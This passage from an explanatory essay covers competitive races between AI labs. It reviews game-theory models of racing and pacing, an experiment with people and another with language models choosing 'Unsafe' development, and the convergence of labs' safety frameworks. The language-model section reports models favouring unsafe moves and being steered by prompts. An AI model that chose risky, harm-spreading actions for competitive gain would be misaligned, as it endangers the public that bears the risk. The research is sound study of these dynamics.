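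At a hazard of 0.9, both labs would be 16 per cent better off pacing, yet racing remains an equilibrium. For a lab on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, racing is worth 0.345. If it slows down and the rival catches up, its payoff is 0.370 if the rival then paces as well, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The lab's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the stag hunt described earlier. The range of hazards with this problem has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each lab's progress takes profit from the other.

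Patience matters less here than in the repeated game between two labs with a safety practice. When the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on r, because the extra growth and the extra danger start together and last equally long. But if the hazard rises during the race, patience favours pacing, because patient labs give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a lab then gains less by racing. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs can.

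Fudenberg and Koh say that only pacing survives in the high-hazard case, which is slightly more than they prove. They rule out the plan of racing in every position, but not every other plan that involves some racing. When a lab is exactly tied with a rival that always races, it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier anyway.

More troubling, the pacing plan calls for restraint only near the threshold. Tied labs that have gone slightly past it stop and wait for safety to catch up. Labs that have gone further race forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while their existing models kept them in danger. In the example, at a hazard of 0.9, labs race rather than wait if safety would need more than about 0.12 time units to catch up. If the frontier is already well beyond what safety research can handle, this equilibrium gives little reason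 to expect restraint.

### What threats add

If the labs can remember what each has done, they can use a trigger strategy that punishes a deviation with an endless race. Fudenberg and Koh show in Proposition 3 that permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is possible exactly when each lab values pacing at least as much as joint racing, now and at every later point on the path. The proof covers a wide range of profit functions, but it requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, since otherwise the threat to race might not be credible.

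No punishment can be harsher than a race, because a lab can always secure at least the value of racing by choosing to race. The threat of a race is therefore enough to sustain pacing whenever any threat could, which is when pacing is worth more than racing. In the example this again requires a hazard of at least 0.5, so trigger strategies sustain permanent pacing only at hazards where the danger alone could. A deviating lab gets no windfall like the 16 in the first section's table, because its rival responds at once and capability builds up gradually.

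Memory can also help the labs coordinate on something worse. Suppose the hazard lies between the two cutoffs and profits grow so fast with a lab's own capability that α exceeds r + λ. The labs can then take turns, one racing ahead into danger while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that both can earn more this way than by pacing, and that the threat of an all-out race keeps each to its turn. This would be successful tacit coordination, but the public would be right to want it to fail. (It can't happen in the worked example, where r is too high.)

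Self-interest limits the danger somewhat. A lab can pause alone and leave its rival in front, and the rival has its own reason to be careful because a disaster would ruin both labs. Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date when safety advances at more than half of full speed and r exceeds α. The bound holds in every equilibrium where the labs start on the threshold and neither would want to change its plan, whatever has happened so far.

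### Models that rivals cannot see

Labs build and use models before they release them, so a rival may see a deviation only after the deviation has produced a lead. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, poses no danger and is hidden from the rival.

A lab that starts racing in secret gains on its rival for L units of time. The rival then discovers the deviation and races as well, but it never closes the gap of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, the value of deviating is

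B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time before discovery and the second the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Pacing holds as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4, and the two are equal when

e^(−2.4L) = (1/2.4 − 0.4)/(1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232,

which gives L = 0.61. The longest tolerable lag shrinks quickly as racing becomes safer, to 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.6. Below 0.5 no lag is short enough.

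At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag. This differs from the simple detection-lag formula, under which every practice fails if cheating stays hidden for long enough, because there a cheater ran no risk of its own. Here the secret racer will eventually have to deploy a dangerous model to profit from it. (Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag as well, so a high hazard makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.)

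In the example, a lab would also gain little by racing in secret. Even if the rival never noticed, racing at a hazard of 0.9 would be worth 0.417 instead of 0.400, a gain of about 4 per cent. A modest penalty from customers or staff could cancel that gain.

The tolerable lag of 0.61 time units can't be reliably converted into months. If r = 3 corresponds to an ordinary discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one time unit is 30 years and the tolerable lag is 18 years. If instead the labs' profits would double every year in a tied race, the lag is about ten and a half months, but the discount rate is then over 200 per cent a year. No choice of time unit makes both figures realistic. The model shows that hidden progress makes pacing harder, but not how much secrecy real labs could tolerate.

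Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them and track models before deployment. In their model, this matters in the middle range of hazards, where the labs would pace if they could see each other in time. Their assumption that internal models are harmless and useless until deployment is doubtful. If a lab can use a hidden model to speed up its own research, its secret lead grows faster, which favours racing. If the hidden model can itself cause a disaster, the lab faces the danger sooner, which makes secret racing less attractive but also endangers a rival that doesn't know about the risk.

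### Races that happen only once

The older models have gloomier results. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

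If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it. It also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases, with n teams, in which it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates it.

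The chance of disaster also rises if the teams learn about each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, it goes from 50 to 67 per cent when both capabilities are public, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This looks like the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's finding on hidden models, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn about a rival's precautions. Visibility gives labs that expect to compete again a way to respond, though news that a rival is close may well do harm if labs believe they are in the last race.

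*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that decide only once. Each firm chooses how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

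The same logic applies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when a lab is tied with a rival that always races, because slowing down would give up profit without saving anyone. The result is stronger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where every player's payoff contains the same risk term. That term cancels out of the condition for when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. Whether shared danger restrains a lab therefore depends on whether the lab can reduce it, which is possible if the lab leads or its rival would slow down too, but not if it expects the rival to go ahead regardless.

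Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that even in a one-shot model, a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too.

### What makes up the incentive to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate forces that push labs to race. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research and keep that share throughout. A month's delay lets safety knowledge accumulate, and a lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

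Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's final value. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. In Gan's calibration the sum is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds to the industry's total. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A rule that bound all three labs would leave only the 0.25 points from discounting.

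Racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent.

Gan presents these as scenario figures. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 7.5 deserves particular caution because Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then sets κ to whatever value produces that result. The contest's contribution is therefore whatever remains after accounting for the other two forces. Its share of the difference in catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39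 per cent. If full-speed racing carried a 25 per cent risk instead, the figures would be 69 and 20 per cent. The calculation gives good reason to think the contest matters, but the size of its share is much less certain.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint may achieve little. If one lab adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The rivals slow down, as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but the industry gets only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

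### Relaxing the assumptions

Some of Fudenberg and Koh's simplifications make pacing look harder than it is. The labs in their model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a lab that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace. They also assume that development is free, but real labs pay heavily for computing power, and a slower pace would let them put off some of that spending.

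Most of the other simplifications favour pacing. For example, the model gives both labs the same profit function. If the hazard is 0.9 but one lab profits more from its own capability, with an α of 3 instead of 2, pacing is worth 0.500 to that lab and racing is worth 0.526. Pacing lasts only if both labs prefer it, so it fails here even though the other lab would still rather pace.

Labs may also differ in how far along they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries of unequal capability that each choose between racing and pausing. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The laggard also races in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, but does no harm there, since it adds no danger while it is behind and stops racing once it catches up. The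 plan therefore works only if a lab that has spent months catching up is willing to settle for a tie.

Disagreement about the hazard has much the same effect as a difference in profit. If one lab puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the more optimistic lab expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. Evidence that persuades only the cautious lab doesn't change this outcome. The labs also need to agree on where the safety threshold lies. Everyone can see the threshold in the theoretical model, which makes it a perfect focal point. Real labs have no such line, so an honest disagreement about whether an AI model is safe enough could look like a deviation and set off a race.

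Nobody in the model controls safety progress, and the effect of letting labs do so is harder to predict. If labs could raise g by spending more on safety research, both cutoffs would fall. But each lab would be tempted to leave the expense to its rival, because the threshold moves for both. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk in the cases where safety research is more productive than in the baseline. Fudenberg and Koh's labs behave differently because they can settle at a completely safe speed, whereas Gan's face some danger at any speed.

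Safety knowledge may also depend on the frontier, if researchers learn most from studying the newest models. Then the threshold would move more slowly whenever the labs slowed down, and waiting for safety to catch up would be less worthwhile. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay its own deployment to learn from a rival's experiments. They also find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike.

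New labs entering the race would hurt pacing most directly. The danger depends on whichever lab is furthest ahead, so a third lab that raced past two pacing ones would undo their restraint and leave them no reason to hold back. In Gan's calibration, two racing labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. With three labs, the research share rises to 50 per cent and the risk to 75 per cent. With four, the share is 95 per cent and the risk 81 per cent. These figures assume that extra labs add no danger at a given research share. If each extra lab does add danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

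## Experiments with people and language models in a development race

Game theory can identify the stable outcomes of a race between AI labs, but real people may not reach any of them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play out such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Participants were about 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent came from South Africa.

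Each player took the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round, which made its expected length nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

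Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race but did not harm the other player. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk if the maximum was 60 per cent.

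### When safety is stable

Suppose first that each player makes the same move in every round, and let p be the maximum risk. If both play Safe, each expects 59 units, which is half the prize plus 9 units from the rounds. If both play Unsafe, each expects 68(1−p). If only one plays Unsafe, that player always wins and expects 121.6(1−p), while the Safe player gets 5.4.

If both play Safe, neither gains by switching as long as 59 ≥ 121.6(1−p), so p must be at least about 0.515. If both play Unsafe, neither gains by switching as long as 68(1−p) ≥ 5.4, so p must be at most about 0.921. All-Unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, and all-Safe is the only one when p is above 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria and the race is a stag hunt.

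| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed to play Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Never enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% | 56% |

The first three columns of figures show a player's expected earnings. The fourth shows how likely the rival must be to play Safe for a player to earn more by playing Safe too. This threshold falls from 68 to 3 per cent between the two higher treatments. Domingos and Han had publicly preregistered a prediction that people would play Unsafe at different rates in the two, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10 per cent treatment, which they added later, Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants'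 choices of gambles before the race, a standard measure of appetite for risk, did not predict how they played.

Allowing players to change their moves during the race makes the mismatch worse. A player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit, because a rival can play Unsafe once and then stay half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that rival finishes first, has only a 10 per cent chance of then losing the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units instead of 59. A player who copied the Unsafe move would catch up a round later. Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these included, always playing Safe was never an equilibrium. The only equilibrium at 90 per cent was to start Safe and copy, while at 10 and 60 per cent players had to start Unsafe to be in equilibrium.

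Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players tend to imitate the strategies that earn most. At its reference settings, Unsafe play drops from very common to almost nonexistent once the maximum risk passes roughly 60 per cent. The participants' behaviour showed no such drop, and the model fitted their behaviour best when it assumed much weaker imitation of success and more random experimentation.

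### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's last choice influenced players more than the risk did. Among players who had chosen Safe in the last round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of switching to about 65 per cent. People also copy each other in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so this is probably the finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory.

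The size of this copying effect is less certain. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that a player chose Unsafe by only about a third (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

A trigger strategy requires players to be willing to answer a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own, but here that willingness did not keep the pairs safe. Copying sustains unsafe play as well as safe play. If two strict copiers both start with Unsafe, they will never stop, and if only one does, they will take turns playing Unsafe until the race ends.

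Labs that fall behind may well take more risks, but this experiment gives the idea only modest support, less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player trailed (p = 0.048). That estimate adjusts for the player's first move, and without the adjustment p is 0.11. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The analyses of copying and race position were also exploratory, and Domingos and Han caution against reading them as cause and effect.

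### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. They compared the models' first five rounds with the human participants' first five.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
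| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

People varied far more than any one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races covered all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into two. A simple classifier given five rounds of play correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97 per cent of the time and people 33 per cent.

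Some models responded to the risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 54 per cent of rounds when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at 10 per cent and almost never at 90, and its overall rate suggests that it played Safe at 60 too. In each treatment, Claude's choice is the one that earns a pair more if both players make it. This apparent tacit coordination is much easier to achieve with a copy of oneself, because whatever leads one copy to play Safe will usually lead the other to do the same, and rival labs can't rely on being so alike.

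For races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues tested only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither model shows a steady effect of adding companies, and the design could not have isolated one, because each figure comes from only 30 races and the payoffs change with the number of companies. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four and loses 0.2 units in a group of five. The experiments on pricing are better evidence about group size.

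It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. In the models tested this way, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore a poor guide to what lab leaders would do, but they show how strongly a company that delegated such decisions to a model could influence them through its prompt.

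### From players to labs

The human experiment made coordination easier than it is for labs in one respect, because each player saw the other's move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. If people with this much information still play Unsafe more than half the time, better monitoring alone may not be enough to keep labs safe.

But the players were strangers who could not talk, played about nine rounds together and never dealt with each other again. Labs can communicate, and restraint should be easier for them as long as they expect to keep competing.

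The small stakes probably matter most for the puzzling result that people treated a maximum risk of 90 per cent like one of 60 per cent. Someone playing for £2 has little reason to work out the odds, whereas a lab can pay people to do so. But labs, unlike the participants, don't know the exact risk, so a lab that wants to race can choose to believe the lower of two estimates.

The biggest limitation is that a player who fell behind was not harmed by the rival's setback, so the experiment cannot show whether fear of a shared disaster would hold people back. People outside the race could not be harmed either. Some players might have been more careful if their Unsafe moves had put other people's money at risk.

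### Pledges with and without sanctions

The experiment grew out of earlier evolutionary models of AI races. In the first, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the first team to complete a fixed number of steps wins a large prize. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as Safe ones but risk losing everything. When the prize can be won soon, teams earn more on average if all are Safe than if all are Unsafe, as long as the probability of losing everything is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation of successful teams favours safety only when that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). If Unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. At probabilities between the two, teams end up Unsafe even though they would all do better if all were Safe.

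With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe team that wins the prize. Copying a rival's last move does not help, because a Safe team has already fallen behind by the time it responds. Safe and copying teams come to dominate when the prize is so distant that everyday earnings matter more than winning it.

In the short race, it makes little difference whether an Unsafe team's disaster also hits its Safe rival, because the rival has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. The labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more reason to fear a shared disaster because it would end profitable businesses they already run.

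In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let Safe teams punish an Unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slowed the punisher. A real company might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishment reduced Unsafe play where all the teams would have earned more by playing Safe. When punishing slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also reduced Unsafe play at low risk, where the teams would have earned more by playing Unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but their measure of welfare counts only what the racing teams earn. If Unsafe development harms the public, some of that slowdown may be worthwhile even though the teams earn less.

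A voluntary pledge can target the punishment more precisely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each team can offer beforehand to stay Safe throughout, and the pledge takes effect only if both offer. Only a team that breaks its pledge can be punished, by its rival or by an outside institution. A team that refuses to pledge can play Unsafe without being punished, but teams that offered to pledge will play Unsafe against it too.

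At low risk, most teams refuse to pledge, and they race. At somewhat higher risk, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it. At still higher risk, most teams stay Safe without pledging. Compared with punishing all Unsafe play, pledges avoid slowing teams down at low risk and improve safety in the middle range when punishment is not very efficient.

These pledges work only because breaking one hurts the team that breaks it. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some teams pledge and then play Unsafe anyway. In the model, if there is no punishment, a team that breaks its pledge earns exactly what an Unsafe team earns against a Safe one. The pledge would then not deter cheating, and would even help the cheating team by leading its rival to stay Safe.

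## How the labs' safety frameworks came to resemble one another

In Han and colleagues' models, a pledge to stay Safe helped only if breaking it carried a penalty. Frontier labs began making real pledges in 2023 by publishing safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required for different model capabilities. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, and the frameworks looked much alike. Tacit coordination could explain the similarity, but so could imitation, a shared adviser, a joint promise to governments or a law.

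### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023 and says it hoped other companies would draw on the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR itself with the concept of a responsible scaling policy.

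Publishing a safety framework stopped being purely voluntary in May 2024, a few days after Google released one, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Four more companies signed later. Naver, a Korean internet company, and Magic, a coding start-up, published theirs in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 waited until February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened.

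Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed the pledge. Of the other 17 signatories, nine kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

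The labs have kept rewriting these documents. The table gives the latest version from each of the five largest American developers.

| Lab | First version | Latest version | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
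| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control (as of August 2025) |

### Why this form was easy to copy

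Almost all the frameworks work in the same way. The lab names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the lab applies stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions or tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the core of all such frameworks in much the same way.

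This form was well suited to become a focal point. It was the first available, and no other lab had published a competing template, so a company that wanted a safety policy in 2024 had an obvious place to start. A lab that promises safeguards for a capability no model yet has also gives up nothing that year, and is tempted to deviate only once a model gains that capability. A rule that required every lab to give up 5 per cent of its computing power from the first day would probably have spread more slowly, if at all.

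The labs also converged on some of the content. Anthropic set its main biological threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts its "High" threshold at meaningful help to novices, which it defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's "High" level includes meaningful help to a medium-skilled person, and Microsoft also gives a science education as its example.

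Part of this threshold is the sort of line that Schelling thought rivals could keep to, because helping a novice make a known weapon differs in kind from helping an expert invent a new one. But "significantly" and "meaningful" are matters of degree, so two honest labs could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

xAI chose numbers instead. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, a model may go on sale if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Any rival could check a model against these figures if xAI released the results. The second one is very lenient, though, and a precise line in the wrong place may be worse than a vague one, because the lab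 can truthfully say it complied.

### What the twelve policies share

METR compared the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
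| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks are most alike on provisions that don't require a lab to change its plans, and least alike on those that could stop it or reveal an embarrassing result. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. In 2026, several labs weakened their pledges to pause, so the count also makes current commitments look stronger than they are.

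Of the twelve policies, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and ten cover cyberattacks, but only six cover AI that automates AI research and two cover large-scale manipulation. Meta has since added loss of control in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic had only ever kept cyber operations under assessment, and its February 2026 policy rewrite dropped the reference to them.

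The labs describe security in similar terms but aim for different levels of it. Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which Level 4 should stop most attacks by states. Google reserved Level 4 for models that could automate AI research, and said the whole field would have to adopt it together. Until this year, it recommended only Level 2 for a model that could help with biological weapons. It now asks for "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. In 2025, xAI aimed to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state.

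The frameworks differ most on accountability, despite their full marks for it. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that the release warrants such testing and testers are available. Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". Anthropic committed to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same policies on 65 criteria, using a stricter standard taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like an executive in charge of risk.

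Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve already had on each criterion. On governance it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Governance provisions should be the easiest to copy, because measures such as appointing a risk officer require no scientific breakthrough. This gap would be hard to explain if the labs had simply been adopting each other's good ideas. They copied the outline of one another's frameworks but left out many of the provisions that would have constrained them.

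### Imitation, promise or law

The order in which the first labs adopted frameworks fits the idea that later labs followed a leader. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google published five months after OpenAI. Google's current framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy pages, METR's comparison and a British government guide from October 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

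Some of the borrowing is nearly word for word. Google says it may change its approach as it gains "experience and insights on the projected capabilities of future frontier models". The same eleven words appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). A few lines later, xAI promises a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" and smaller tests at "appropriate trigger points". Those phrases come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI likely drew on a regulator's text as well as a competitor's.

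Labs can imitate one another without coordinating. They also had common sources of advice. METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts and help to any lab that wants to write a framework. Researchers also move between labs, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Similar people with the same adviser would write similar documents without considering how a rival might respond.

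The cluster of February 2025 is simpler to explain, because the companies had agreed on a deadline at Seoul. Their pledge was explicit, but they made it publicly to governments rather than secretly with one another.

Laws then began to require frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In Europe, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework. xAI seems to have renamed its policy because of SB 53. It had called the policy a "Risk Management Framework", then reissued it as the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which is nearly the name that SB 53 uses. The new version is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published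 a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

Williams and Freund point out that the laws were themselves based on the frameworks. A practice that three labs had adopted without any legal duty became compulsory in California in a little over two years. Tacit coordination through mutual expectations could have been the main reason for adoption only between September 2023 and May 2024, when the three labs took up the practice before there was a Seoul pledge or a statute. Even then, the British government was pressing the labs to publish their safety policies.

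xAI promised in its February 2025 draft framework to publish an updated version within three months, but took six. No rival is known to have loosened its own framework in response, or because Mistral had none. Mistral's case is weak evidence, since the leading labs may not have regarded it as a close competitor. xAI's delay is somewhat better evidence, and it suggests that the labs were not maintaining their policies by threatening to drop them if a rival deviated.

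### The biology safeguards of 2025

Switching on a costly safeguard is a better test of a lab's conduct than publishing a framework, which is easy to time. In 2025, three labs switched on such safeguards within about ten weeks. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and treated it as "High" capability in biology. On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for biological or chemical weapons, and added safeguards while it investigated further.

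OpenAI was already acting on biological risk before Anthropic put its safeguards into use, although the sequence looks like a leader and two followers, much like BP and its rivals in Perth. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and began using them in May 2025. If OpenAI needed a similar amount of time to prepare, it must have started well before May. In February 2025 it warned in its safety report on a research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In April it put a monitor for dangerous biology questions on two new models, o3 and o4-mini.

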